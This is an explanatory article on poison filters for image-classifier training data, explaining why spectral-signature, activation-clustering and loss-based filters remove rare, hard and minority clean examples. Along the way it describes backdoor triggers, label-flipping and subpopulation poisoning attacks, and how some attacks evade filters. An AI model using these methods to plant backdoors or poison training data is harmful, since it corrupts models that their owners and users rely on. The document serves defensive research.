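# How poison filters remove rare, hard and minority training examples

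## Poison filters and the two errors they make

A poison filter is a procedure for removing data that an attacker planted in a machine-learning model's training set. It gives every example a suspicion score and deletes the examples that score highest. Filters also delete data that nobody tampered with. Examples that are difficult, mislabelled by accident, or from rare categories or small subgroups are more likely to be deleted because they tend to score high. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, so it may not apply to other kinds of model.

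### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts the attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's overall error rate. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify inputs that the attacker picked beforehand. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a chosen pattern, the trigger, without changing its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

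*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) gives a simple example of a backdoor. It uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes of 5,000 each. The attacker takes pictures of planes, turns one pixel near the bottom right corner grey, and labels the pictures "bird". A person could mistake the grey pixel for a bit of cloud. Training on 250 of these poisoned images, along with the rest of the data, is enough to teach a network that the pixel means "bird". The resulting models put about 90% of test images carrying the trigger into the attacker's class, a share known as the attack success rate. They scored 92–93% on ordinary test images, the same as a model trained on clean data, so an owner who checked only the usual accuracy figure would not notice the backdoor.

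Inspection by eye is a weak safeguard. Some attackers leave every label correct and change the pixels only slightly. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite research in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such poisoned images. Datasets collected from the web are also far too large to check by hand, so defenders use automatic filters. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists such filtering as a dominant defence before training.

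### How a filter works

Most filters follow the same four steps:

1. Train a first model on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. Use that model to compute a suspicion score for every example.
3. Delete the examples whose scores lie beyond a cut-off.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

The first step deliberately produces a model with the backdoor in it. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls this a post-hoc workflow, in which the defender lets the attack succeed on a throwaway model and then looks for its traces. When Tran and colleagues ran their method on the raw pixels, the poisoned images did not stand out enough to detect. They did stand out in the network's representation, the vector of internal activations that it computes for each input, usually in a late layer. Training amplifies the grey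 pixel there because it predicts the label "bird" very well. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) also rely on a backdoored model in *RPP*. They train their first model only briefly, but assume that it has learned the trigger by the time scoring starts.

For the second and third steps, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, give a general form. A score function s(x, y) takes an input x with its label y and returns a number for how anomalous the pair is. The defender keeps the example if s(x, y) is below a threshold τ for class y, and discards it otherwise. The score may be the distance from x to the average of its class, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, or the loss, meaning the penalty that the first model incurs on that example. (The two distances can come straight from the input features, in which case the defender needs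 no first model.)

Each of these scores measures some way in which an example stands out, not whether someone tampered with it. Using them to find poison relies on an inference about the attacker: poisoned data that resembled clean data would hardly change the model, so an effective attacker has to plant something different. Even if that is right, an example that looks different need not have come from an attacker. Koh and colleagues also designed attacks that get past these scores, so filters that use them can miss poison too.

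The cut-off can be a threshold or a removal quota. A threshold removes everything above some score, so the number of deletions depends on the data. A removal quota fixes the number or fraction in advance, for example the top 5% of each class. Tran and colleagues use a quota based on the defender's upper bound on the number of poisoned images. The filter deletes one and a half times that bound from every class. With a bound of 250 and ten classes, it deletes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 must be clean.

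### Counting the errors

A poison filter can make two kinds of error, keeping a poisoned example or removing a clean one. Suppose a dataset holds 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and a filter removes 1,000 images, 450 of them poisoned. The filter has kept 50 poisoned images and removed 550 clean ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clean | 550 | 48,950 | 49,500 |
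| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

Three measures come out of this table:

- The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the filter removes: 450 of 500, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that the filter removes: 550 of 49,500, or about 1.1%.
- The clean share of removals is the share of removed examples that were clean: 550 of 1,000, or 55%.

The last two figures describe the same 550 images. They differ widely because clean images outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1, so even a small fraction of the clean images is a large number compared with the poisoned ones. If T is the true positive rate, F the false positive rate and p the poisoned fraction of the dataset, the clean share of removals equals F(1 − p) / (F(1 − p) + Tp). If the poisoned fraction rises from 1% to 10% while T and F stay the same, the clean share drops from 55% to 10%. The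 filter still removes the same fraction of clean images, but it also removes more poisoned ones because there are more in the dataset.

When the data contains no poison, every removal is a mistake. Qi and colleagues ran eight filters on unpoisoned data, and the filters deleted 0.8% to 15% of CIFAR-10 and 2.1% to 39.1% of GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The number of images flagged can also vary from run to run. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) trained five models on clean CIFAR-10 and applied a filter that looks for a suspicious minority cluster in each class. The filter flagged nothing in three runs, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two, or 3.5% and 3.0% of the dataset. Tamang has no explanation for the difference yet.

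Computing any of the three measures requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Experimenters know this because they planted the poison themselves. A defender filtering a real dataset can see that the filter removed 1,000 images but not how many of them were poisoned, so the defender cannot compute the measures.

Papers define "false positive rate" differently. Qi and colleagues and Tamang define it as above, as the share of all clean examples that a filter removes. Han and colleagues use it for the share of removed examples that are clean. The choice of definition can change which filter ranks higher. In one of Han and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, with 500 poisoned images, their own filter removed 844 images on average, 482 of them poisoned. Deep k-NN, an older filter that compares an image's label with the labels of similar images, removed 205, of which 19 were poisoned. Deep k-NN did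 much worse by Han and colleagues' definition, at 91% against 43%, but better by the share of all clean images lost, at about 0.4% against 0.7%. Its rate on the second measure was lower because it removed few images overall, and its true positive rate was 4%.

The phrase "false positive rate" can even change meaning within a paper. *PiDAn* (2022) describes a filter that first decides which classes contain poison and then picks out images within them. It reports false positive rates for both steps, first the share of clean classes wrongly flagged and then the share of clean images wrongly picked out. In one test, with 20 classes of 800 genuine images each, the second rate was 4.4%. If that rate covers only the class under attack, as the procedure implies, it amounts to about 35 images, or 0.2% of the genuine images in the dataset.

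A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which population it was measured on. *TraceGuard* (2026) mixed clean image-text examples from several sources in equal numbers and ran its filter on the mixture. The filter removed 20% of the examples overall, but 5.7% of those from one source and 41.4% of those from another. When the second source was filtered by itself, the rate was 5%, so the rate for the same examples depended on what they were mixed with.

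The same can happen in the worked table. Suppose 300 of the 550 wrongly removed images came from a subgroup of 500. The false positive rate would still be 1.1% over the whole dataset, but 60% for the subgroup.

### Four kinds of clean data at risk

A tail class is a class with far fewer training examples than the largest ones. Lin and colleagues give the examples of medical diagnosis, where healthy samples might outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to 1, and driving, where some traffic signs and road hazards rarely appear. They measure the skew by the imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. CIFAR-10 has a ratio of 1, so it is an unusually easy test for a filter.

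Small subgroups are harder to spot, because the class that contains them may be large. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, study CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used to train models to tell blond people from everyone else. Most of the blond people are women, and blond men are the smallest group in the data. Another of their datasets, Waterbirds, has few pictures of water birds against a land background. In both datasets, a group is a class combined with another attribute, such as sex or background. The defender can always count the examples in each class, but the other attribute often isn't recorded, since recording it may be expensive or intrude on privacy. A defender can therefore delete most of a subgroup without any record that it existed.

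Hard examples are correctly labeled and may belong to a common class and a common subgroup, but the model fits them poorly. One example is an image of a cat curled up so that neither its ears nor its legs show. *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (2023) gives a rough idea of how common hard examples are. Its screening step rejected an average of 3.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images across five attacks, and the model misclassified most of the rejected images anyway.

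The last kind is the accidentally mislabelled example. If an annotator labels a picture of a plane "bird" by mistake, the result differs from the poisoned image of Tran and colleagues by a single pixel. Filters are likely to remove such examples. Deep k-NN, for instance, flags any image whose label disagrees with the most common label among its nearest neighbours, whatever caused the disagreement. These images count as clean here because no attacker touched them, although removing them may do no harm and could even help.

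The four kinds overlap. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues point out that examples from minority groups are often difficult to learn, so a photograph of a blond man may be at risk both as a minority example and as a hard one. Separating the kinds is still useful because they need different checks. Counting labels reveals a tail class, finding a lost subgroup requires attribute records, and telling a hard example from a mislabelled one usually requires a person to look at the picture.

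### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Researchers usually judge the damage from a filter by retraining the model and measuring its average accuracy on a test set. Large losses in small groups barely change this average. Suppose a subgroup makes up 100 of the 10,000 images in a test set. If filtering lowers the model's accuracy on the subgroup by 30 percentage points, the model makes 30 more mistakes. Those mistakes lower the average by only 0.3 points, which researchers could easily attribute to chance variation between training runs.

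Worst-group accuracy avoids the dilution because the experimenter computes accuracy separately for every group and reports the lowest figure. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran EPIC, a filter that deletes examples whose effect on training is isolated from the rest, on a tenth of CelebA. Average accuracy was 94.0% and worst-group accuracy was 40.5%. When they repeated the experiment but stopped the filter from deleting any under-represented example, average accuracy was almost unchanged at 93.9%, but worst-group accuracy rose to 54.8%. The attack almost never succeeded in either version, so the two filters would have looked equivalent on average accuracy and attack success alone.

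The measure requires someone to annotate the groups in the test set, and it misses harm to any group that nobody thought to mark. It is also noisy for small groups. With 100 test images, sampling error alone can shift a group's accuracy by about five points in either direction, which is small enough to detect a drop of 30 points but too large to detect a drop of three.

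## Why rare clean data scores like poison

Two published proofs, one about representations and one about loss, help to explain when a filter will confuse rare clean data with poison.

### When a small group stands out

Tran and colleagues filter one class at a time. Their method averages the representations of all images with the same label, then finds the direction along which the representations vary most around that average. An image's score is its squared distance from the average, measured only along that direction.

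The method relies on a lemma about a class that mixes two groups, a main group and a small one that makes up a fraction ε of the class. Let Δ be the gap between the averages of the two groups, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The filter can separate the groups if

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The two groups count as separated here if less than a fraction ε of the main group scores above some cut-off and less than a fraction ε of the small group scores below it.

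The proof has two steps. First, mixing the groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the gap, so when this term is large compared with σ², the direction of greatest variance must lie close to the gap. Second, Chebyshev's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its average, so the groups barely overlap along that direction.

With σ = 1, a group that makes up 10% of the class satisfies the condition if it lies at least 7.7 units from the main group. A 2% group must lie at least 17.3 units away and a 1% group at least 24.5, because smaller groups add less variance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may also catch groups that lie closer.

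Tran and colleagues describe the small group as data that an attacker added, but their proof depends only on the group's size, average and spread. A legitimate subgroup with the same properties is just as easy to separate, and a filter that deletes the highest-scoring examples will delete its members.

### A class that contains both a subgroup and poison

The filter scores examples along a single direction, and a clean subgroup can also shift that direction away from the poison. For example, a class of 5,000 images might contain a clean subgroup that makes up 10% of the images, with another 2% poisoned. Each group has a variance of 1 in every direction around its own centre. The subgroup's centre is 8 units from the main group's centre, and the poison's centre is 15 units from the main group's centre in a perpendicular direction.

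| | Images | Distance from main group | Variance added | Score at the group's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 4,400 | 0 | – | 0.5 |
| Clean subgroup | 500 | 8 | 5.8 | 51 |
| Poison | 100 | 15 | 4.4 | 11 |

The third column of numbers comes from the term in the proof. The subgroup adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 64, or about 5.8, to the variance along its own direction, and the poison adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 225, or about 4.4, along its own. The direction of greatest variance is therefore close to the subgroup's, and the poison tilts it by about 10 degrees. The subgroup scores far higher than the poison along that direction, although the poison lies almost twice as far from the main group.

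Suppose the defender correctly guesses that the class holds at most 100 poisoned images. The removal quota is one and a half times that, so the filter deletes 150 images, or 3% of the class. All 150 come from the subgroup, which loses 30% of its members, and all 100 poisoned images stay. To delete half of the poisoned images, the filter would have to remove about 570 images, including the entire subgroup.

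The same filter works if the subgroup is absent. The greatest variance then lies along the poison's direction, and the centre of the poison scores about 215. The quota of 150 takes out all 100 poisoned images and 50 others. (The poison falls short of the lemma's condition here, with a squared gap of 225 against a required 270, and the filter catches it anyway.)

The filter would target the poison instead if the poison lay more than about 17 units away, because it would then add more variance than the subgroup. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the difference between clean and poisoned representations to be much larger than the differences among clean ones.

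Their measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that the margin varies between classes. They report each class's leading singular value, which measures spread along the direction of greatest variance. Adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised it from 1,194 to 1,613, while adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The clean birds already varied a lot along one direction, so the poison stood out less. With 250 poisoned images in the class, the filter missed 57 among the birds and 24 among the cats.

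Tran and colleagues also tested a mixed class by merging cats and dogs into "pets", planting poisoned cars in it, and running the filter in eight configurations. The filter removed every poisoned image each time, so a varied class does not always hide poison. But cats and dogs were equally common, so neither was a small group, and a network trained to give both the same label may represent them similarly. The researchers also counted only the poisoned images that survived, and did not track which cats and dogs the quota deleted.

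### What high loss can and cannot distinguish

Other filters score each example by its loss, which is high when the model gives the example's label a low probability. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove a result about these scores for a model that chooses between two classes, each split into two groups by some attribute. For example, the classes could be blond and non-blond people, and the groups could be men and women. The attacker takes examples from the group that the model fits best and flips their labels.

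The two class probabilities add up to 1, so flipping the label turns an average probability of p into 1 − p. Suppose the model gives the correct label an average probability of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.85 in three of the groups and 0.40 in the fourth, a minority group. Poison made by flipping labels in the first group then averages 0.02, lower than the average for any legitimate group.

Their lemma generalizes this. It assumes that the model fits its best group better than it would fit poison made from any group, which is plausible when the attacker can insert only a few examples. But the lemma adds little to this assumption, since subtracting both sides from 1 gives its conclusion.

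A theorem then extends the result from averages to individual examples. It assumes that the probabilities for the legitimate group and for the poison are independent and have the same standard deviation, s. If g is the gap between the two averages, a random legitimate example has a lower loss than a random poisoned one with probability above 1 − δ, provided that

s ≤ (g/2) × √(1/√(1 − δ) − 1)

In the example g is 0.38, so a 90% guarantee requires s to be at most 0.044. To meet this limit, the model would have to give almost every minority example a probability close to 0.40, but a real minority group is likely to include some examples that the model confidently gets right and others that it gets badly wrong.

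Methods that give high-loss examples more weight can also amplify poison. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a model, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and repeats them many times in a second model's training data. This is meant to help minority groups, but it also repeats high-loss poison. On CelebA, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time with this method and 0.3% of the time when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues kept the poison out of the repeated set.

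The theorem by itself favors filtering, because if poison always had the highest loss, the right cut-off would remove it and keep the minority group. In the example, any cut-off between 0.02 and 0.40 would work on average. The case that filters harm minority groups therefore rests on experiments, in which EPIC deleted poisoned examples and members of the smallest group at similar rates.

Results in practice can be worse than the theorem suggests, for at least two reasons. First, a defender who overestimates the amount of poison will set the removal quota too high, and the filter will also remove examples from the group with the next-highest loss. Second, the theorem covers only examples with flipped labels and no trigger. Once a model has learned a trigger, it fits the poisoned examples well and their loss falls, which can leave the minority group with the highest loss.

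Some filters look instead for examples that the model learns unusually easily. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these filters to spare minority groups but to fail against an attacker who plants only a few examples, because a model does not learn such poison easily.

### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no score can separate poison from rare clean data without an assumption about the data or the attack. They regard a trigger as one more feature of an image, like a background or an item of clothing.

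They support this with an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Hats already occur in ImageNet, though rarely. A model trained on the altered data was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hat worked as a trigger even though every altered picture was correctly labelled and looked at least somewhat realistic.

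Models can learn triggers that no attacker planted. Khaddaj and colleagues show that adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers could make a CIFAR-10 model predict "deer".

Such natural backdoors are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. One was a patch covering 0.9% of the image that made a model assign about 94% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single class. Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also studies them as a possible source of false positives in backdoor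 detection.

This evidence comes from examining finished models, so it applies to filters only indirectly. It shows that a model can have trigger-like behaviour without having been attacked. But a patch found by searching a model may not appear in any training image, so a filter may have nothing to delete.

Suppose one person collects 100 genuine photographs of cats in hats, and an attacker plants the same 100 photographs in another person's dataset. If the two datasets are otherwise identical, any filter that sees only the data must treat them the same way, so it will either wrongly delete the photographs from the first dataset or wrongly keep them in the second.

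Classical robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with corrupted data, avoids this by assuming that clean data follows a distribution of known shape, such as a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that almost no formal description of this kind exists for image datasets. Defences have to assume something else, and they identify four common choices:

- Poisoned and clean examples separate in the model's representations, as Tran and colleagues assume. An attacker who knows this can design poison that does not separate.
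- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size. The hats violate this.
- Training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. Attacks that leave the labels correct can violate this.
- Features that occur in many examples are enough for good accuracy, so the model can do without anything rare enough for an attacker to have planted.

The last assumption is about clean data, and Khaddaj and colleagues consider it unrealistic because many useful features occur in only a few examples.

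### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they tie to the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that occurs in the same number of training images. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether an image contains cat ears. For each feature, let g(k) be the model's average margin on images that have it, when exactly k training images have it too. The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the improvement from one more training image with the feature. The assumption compares strengths at a k equal to a set fraction of the number of training images that have the feature.

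The justification is that a model does badly on triggered images before an attack and well after a successful one. Its output must therefore rise steeply at some value of k. But it may not rise steeply at the value where the defender measures it, and in one experiment it did not.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attack settings on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data. In seven settings, ranking the images by estimated strength placed a random poisoned image above a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, with 5% poison, it did so 61% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each subset held half of the data, and at that size adding more poisoned images no longer changed the model's output, so the measured strength was almost zero. Reducing the subsets to 30% of the data raised the figure to 99%.

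Under this assumption, rare clean data is safe as long as its features are weaker than the trigger. But some rare features are strong. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where each added photograph quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while another picture containing sky or grass makes little difference. In a dataset without poison, the strongest feature must be natural, and a filter that always deletes the highest-scoring images may delete the ones that contain it.

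They reply that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a more effective backdoor, so a defence has no reason to single out the attacker's version. That is reasonable if security is the only aim, but someone who wants the model to recognise the rare breed still loses the photographs. The filter also deletes a good deal of clean data, because in most settings it removes the highest-scoring 10% of examples. Where poison made up 1.5% of the dataset, the filter must have removed clean images amounting to at least 8.5% of the dataset.

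### Poison inside a real subgroup

So far the poison and the rare clean data have been separate groups, but in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) place the poison inside a real subgroup. The attacker uses no trigger and wants the model to fail on that subgroup while behaving normally elsewhere. In the simplest version, the attacker takes examples of the subgroup from a separate dataset, mislabels them and adds them to the training data.

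A small number of poisoned examples can be enough to raise a model's error rate on one subgroup. On CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned images produced a 74% error rate on one subgroup and had little effect on other images. In a task that predicts income from demographic records, accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. That attack used two poisoned records for every genuine member of the subgroup.

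The poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the genuine ones and differ only in their labels. A filter that looks for unusual inputs therefore can't detect them, and a filter based on loss can remove genuine points instead. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial dataset of three groups of 20 points each. They added 30 poisoned points to one group, so that poison outnumbered genuine data there by three to two. The classifier shifted towards the attacker's label, which raised the loss on the genuine points. TRIM, which repeatedly deletes the points with the highest loss and retrains, then deleted genuine points as if they were poison and made the damage worse.

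TRIM had mixed results on real photographs. Jagielski and colleagues ran it on a face dataset and gave it the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know. With two poisoned images for each genuine one, TRIM reduced the damage in 50% of the subgroups and increased it in 37%. In the worst-hit subgroup, it eliminated a loss of 48 percentage points.

They also prove a limit on automatic defences for learning methods that choose each subgroup's label from that subgroup's data alone, as nearest-neighbour classifiers tend to. If n examples fall into k subgroups, the smallest subgroup has at most n/k members. An attacker can add the same number of examples to it with the opposite label, and the data then give no way to tell which label is genuine. The method has less than a 50% chance of recovering the model it would have learned from clean data.

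This attack requires fewer poisoned examples when a subgroup has fewer genuine members, so the smallest subgroups are the easiest to attack. The defender also has the least genuine data to compare against for those subgroups.

Jagielski and colleagues list several limits to the theorem. A neural network may not classify each subgroup independently, and in their experiments no subgroup fell to zero accuracy even when poison outnumbered genuine data by two to one. The theorem also does not apply to defences that involve people. A carefully annotated validation set could reveal the attack if it includes the targeted subgroup.

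A subgroup's vulnerability to poisoning depends on more than its size. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) targeted many subgroups in attacks on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. They compared a normal model's loss on clean data with that of a model that misclassifies the subgroup. The smaller the difference, the fewer poisoned examples the attacker needed. A subgroup's position relative to the rest of the data mattered a great deal when the two classes were well separated, but almost every subgroup was easy to attack when they overlapped.

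An attacker can define a subgroup by clustering representations or by choosing a meaningful property of the data. *Fragile Giants* (2024) finds that subgroups defined by a property are harder to poison, but they are closer to what a real attacker would want to target.

### Newer methods and their assumptions

Recent work has mostly responded by adding information about what clean data looks like. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) acknowledges that assumptions about how poison affects a model may be inevitable. Its premise is that an attack can work only if the poisoned data depends statistically on the clean data, and it proposes a test for whether a once-clean source has since been poisoned. The defender must therefore once have had clean data from that source. A source can also change for innocent reasons, such as beginning to cover a new group of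 people, and a test that detects change could flag that too.

*SCR* (2026) compares training data with a clean reference set. In tests on three image datasets, it found at least 98% of the poison in every setting, with an average false positive rate below 2% on each dataset, and it deleted nothing from the unpoisoned versions. This is strong evidence that outside information can help, but the averages do not show how small subgroups fared. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) treats triggered inputs as a subgroup constructed by an attacker and recommends evaluating such screening within each benign subgroup.

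## Which clean examples each type of filter removes

Filters differ in what they treat as suspicious, so they wrongly remove different clean images. Most of the filters below date from 2018 to 2022, and their inventors tested them on small image datasets against the attacks of the time, so those early figures are mainly of historical interest. The most recent counts come from Han and colleagues, who tested several of the same filters in 2026.

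### Spectral signatures

The spectral signatures filter of Tran and colleagues deletes the images that lie farthest out along the direction in which their class varies most. From every class, including those with no poison, it deletes one and a half times as many images as the defender's upper bound on the number poisoned.

The quota therefore forces the filter to delete many clean images. In their stronger attacks, Tran and colleagues added 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class, which sets the quota at 750 images per class. Even a filter that found every poisoned image would have to delete 250 clean images from the attacked class and 6,750 from the other nine, or 14% of all the clean images. The attacked class would lose 5% of its clean images, and each of the others would lose 15%.

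In a class without poison, the direction of greatest variance reflects a natural difference among the images. The score is the squared distance from the class mean along that direction, so the filter removes images from both ends. If the birds in a dataset varied mainly in how much of the picture they filled, the filter would remove the images where the bird looks largest and smallest.

Tran and colleagues did not count or describe the clean images that their filter deleted. They reported that average accuracy after filtering and retraining was between 92.2% and 93.0% in every experiment with the ten original CIFAR-10 classes and their main type of network, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data.

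Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), however, found in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that filtering with spectral signatures lowered accuracy. They tested the filter against gradient matching, an attack that slightly alters correctly labelled images so that a model trained on them misclassifies one chosen test image. The filter cut the attack success rate from 45% to 10%, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.0%. With a shorter training run, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 92.5% to 90.1%, but the attack success rate fell only from 25% to 17%.

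The "pets" test supports the filter, which removed every poisoned car from a merged class of cats and dogs. Tran and colleagues also reversed the attack by labelling poisoned cats and dogs as cars, and at most six poisoned images survived in any of those eight runs. Accuracy after retraining was between 93.9% and 94.5%. But these accuracy figures cannot show whether the filter removed many more of one animal than the other, because the model only had to label both as pets.

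A later variant called SPECTRE is designed to correct for natural variation. It estimates how the clean images in a class are spread out and rescales the representations so that unusual directions stand out more. Han and colleagues tested it in 2026 on four backdoor attacks that leave every label correct. It reduced the success rate of one attack from 91% to 12% but lowered accuracy by almost five points. The other three attacks still succeeded 56%, 76% and 90% of the time, and accuracy fell by about half a point.

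### Activation clustering

The filter in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for a separate group of examples instead of a direction. It takes the last hidden layer's representations, compresses each to ten numbers, and splits every class in two with k-means, a standard clustering method. The idea is that a network classifies a poisoned example by its trigger and a genuine one by its ordinary features, so the two should form separate clusters.

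K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the filter needs a second rule to decide whether to delete one of them. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Relative size.** A cluster counts as poison if it makes up a smaller share of the class than the defender thinks an attacker could have planted.
- **Silhouette score.** This number measures how well two clusters describe the data. If it is above a threshold, the smaller cluster counts as poison.
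- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the cluster and lets it classify the cluster's examples. The cluster counts as poison if the model puts more of them into some other class than into the class on their label.

If the rule wrongly marks a clean cluster as poison, the filter deletes every example in it. The clean classes that Chen and colleagues tested usually split into two roughly equal parts, and the most uneven splits were 70 to 30. A defender who assumed that up to a third of each class could be poison would therefore have deleted 30% of two clean classes.

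Chen and colleagues suggest a silhouette score threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for flagging a class as poisoned, but three of their ten clean classes scored 0.11. A threshold of 0.10 would have removed between 30% and 42% of the examples in each of those classes, while a threshold of 0.15 would have let at least three poisoned classes pass as clean.

Exclusionary reclassification made no mistakes on the same data, and Chen and colleagues recommend it. It should also be the least likely to flag a legitimate subgroup as poisoned, because it does so only if a model trained without that subgroup assigns more of it to a single wrong class than to the right one. The drawback is that checking both clusters of every class requires training two more models per class.

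A model retrained without a cluster may fail to recognise many of the examples in it. When Chen and colleagues held out one cluster of genuine handwritten 5s, the new model recognised only 57% of them as 5s. The figure was 75% for a class of road signs that were mostly speed limits, and 100% for some other classes.

The filter may split a class with two natural modes into those modes, depending on where the poison lies. Chen and colleagues tested for this problem by combining handwritten 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoning it with other digits. The filter sorted 99.9% of the examples correctly. It did equally well on a class of warning signs that included pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights. They argue that the network didn't need to learn the difference between a 7 and an 8 once both had the same label, but it did need to learn how the poison's original class differed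 from the class under attack. The gap between poison and clean data was therefore wider than any gap within the clean data.

### When the poison does not stand out

That favourable result came from simple images. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) tested both filters on a harder case, 18 backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks used six faint triggers, ranging from a barely visible chessboard over the whole picture to a change in four pixels. Each trigger was used in three attacks, which took the images to be poisoned from one, three or nine classes. Each attack added 500 to 600 poisoned images to the target class.

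They repeated everything with two versions of the same network. The narrow version had a quarter as many convolutional filters as the wide one in most layers and an eighth as many in the last ones. On clean data the two were almost equally accurate, at about 91% and 92%.

Xiang and colleagues helped both filters by telling them which class was under attack, which a real defender would not know, and set the quota for spectral signatures at 1,000 images in that class. The false positive rates below cover only clean images in the attacked class. The main figures are averages over the 18 attacks, with the range in brackets.

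| | Wide network | Narrow network |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures: poison removed | 89% | 47% |
| Spectral signatures: clean images removed | 10.4% (8.4–15.0%) | 15.0% (9.9–18.4%) |
| Activation clustering: poison removed | 91% | 72% |
| Activation clustering: clean images removed | 5.3% (0–29.1%) | 31.3% (0–45.0%) |

The spectral signatures filter deletes a fixed number of images, which explains much of its clean loss. With a quota of 1,000 and 500 to 600 poisoned images, even a perfect filter would delete 400 to 500 clean images, or 8–10% of the class. For each poisoned image it misses, the filter deletes one more clean image. It misses more poisoned images on the narrow network, so it deletes a larger share of clean images there.

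Activation clustering has no quota, so it can do much better or much worse. On the wide network, it deleted less than 0.5% of the clean images in 14 of the 18 attacks. On the narrow network, it deleted more than 20% of them in 16 of the 18.

Xiang and colleagues plotted the representations to find out why. The poisoned images formed a clearly separate group on the wide network but mostly overlapped with the clean images on the narrow one. When the poison is no longer far from the clean images, the best two-way split of the class follows the natural variation among the clean images, which greatly outnumber the poisoned ones. The filter then cuts the class into two large parts, both containing poison, and deletes the smaller one.

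In the worst case, the filter deleted 45% of the clean images in the class and only 31% of the poisoned ones. Deleting the same number of images at random would have removed more of the poisoned ones.

It is less clear why the narrow network mixes the two groups. Its last layers have fewer channels, so a trigger may have to share them with ordinary features, but Xiang and colleagues did not test this. Width cannot be the whole explanation, because Tran and colleagues' poison filter worked well on a network that also had only 64 channels in its last layers, although their triggers were easier to see.

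Newer network designs did not solve the problem. Xiang and colleagues ran six of the attacks on MobileNetV2 and DenseNet, which score 93–95% on clean CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures deleted between 8.9% and 20.3% of the clean images in the attacked class, and in one case removed only 1% of the poison. Activation clustering deleted between 0% and 49.2% of the clean images. Both networks were more accurate than the wide network, so a defender can't make the filter safe just by choosing a more accurate network.

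Average accuracy barely changed after filtering and retraining. In the attack where activation clustering deleted 45% of a class, accuracy fell from 90.8% to 90.3%, and the attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time. Across all 18 attacks and both filters, accuracy never fell by much more than one point. Since each class makes up a tenth of the test set, a ten-point drop in the attacked class would lower the average by one point.

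A defender who did not know the attacked class would also have trouble finding it with the silhouette score. The score missed more than half of the attacks on the wide network, even though Xiang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best without flagging clean data. They also trained six wide networks on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and in each of them at least one clean class scored 0.35 or more, so the threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 from the original tests would have flagged at least one clean class in every network.

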